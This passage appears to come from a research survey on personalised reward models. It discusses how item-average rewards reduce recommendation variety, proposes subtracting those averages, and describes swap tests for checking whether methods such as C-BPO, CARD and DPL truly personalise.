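When the scorer ranked the items itself, it put 3,407 different items first. So the reward contained plenty of information about individual users, but the language model trained on it gave less varied recommendations than before training. Random rewards had almost no effect on variety, which rules out reinforcement learning by itself as the cause. Training on item averages alone left 32 different items in first place, so the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the user evidently contributed to the loss of variety. One likely reason is that recommending an item with a high average earns a good reward for almost everyone, so this is easy to learn.

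The hit rate barely changed when variety fell by more than a third, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. Variety is also an imperfect measure of personalisation, since random recommendations would be varied too. A more direct test would be to swap users' purchase histories and check whether the model predicts Ana's next purchase better from her own history than from Ben's.

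Li, Dong and colleagues propose subtracting each item's average from the reward before training. On sports products, the full score cut the number of top items from 840 to 169. Subtracting the averages brought it back to 699, with a slightly higher hit rate than the full score. On beauty products, the correction lowered the hit rate a little, probably because the averages also contain useful information about what people buy.

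Language models may fail in the same way. If most users reward confident, well-organised answers, training on their personal rewards could produce a model that writes that way for everyone. A developer could score each response with several users' reward models and subtract the average from each user's score. But subtracting the whole average would also remove the reward for being correct, so it would be safer to subtract only part of it.

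### What the contrastive methods have been tested on

Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran their swap test on reward models that choose among finished responses. Eldagla and colleagues tested the reward models RBD and LoRe, and the personalised models in *Personalized RewardBench* were also reward models. None of these studies included C-BPO, CARD, DPL or DEP, which directly compare the target user with other people.

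Of those methods, GPA has had the test closest to a swap. Mondal and colleagues shuffled the expert and novice labels, and most of the differences GPA had found disappeared. For DPL, Qiu and colleagues replaced the chosen comparison users with random ones, and the score fell by less than its usual variation. That test kept the target user the same, so it doesn't show whether DPL's profile fits that user. Comparing C-BPO with BCO isolates the effect of the corrected loss, but an improvement could come from better headlines for everyone.

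Swapping one user's profile for another's would be easy with most of these methods. DPL's profile is text, so a researcher could put one reviewer's profile in another's prompt. CARD stores each user as 128 numbers, which are just as easy to exchange. A swap would be especially informative for CARD, because the matrices that all users share may account for most of its gain.

For C-BPO, one could generate headlines for each journalist's unseen articles with that journalist's own adapter and with the adapters of others who cover the same subjects. The test should use only other adapters that were trained without the target journalist's texts. If Ben's adapter used Ana's headlines as negative examples, training has pushed it away from her writing, and it may do worse on her articles than an adapter that never saw her work. Suppose that on Ana's articles her own adapter scores 0.20 on ROUGE-L,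 Ben's scores 0.17, and Chloe's, which was trained without Ana's headlines, scores 0.19. The gap of 0.03 with Ben's adapter would overstate how much Ana's adapter has learned about her, and the gap of 0.01 with Chloe's would be a better estimate.
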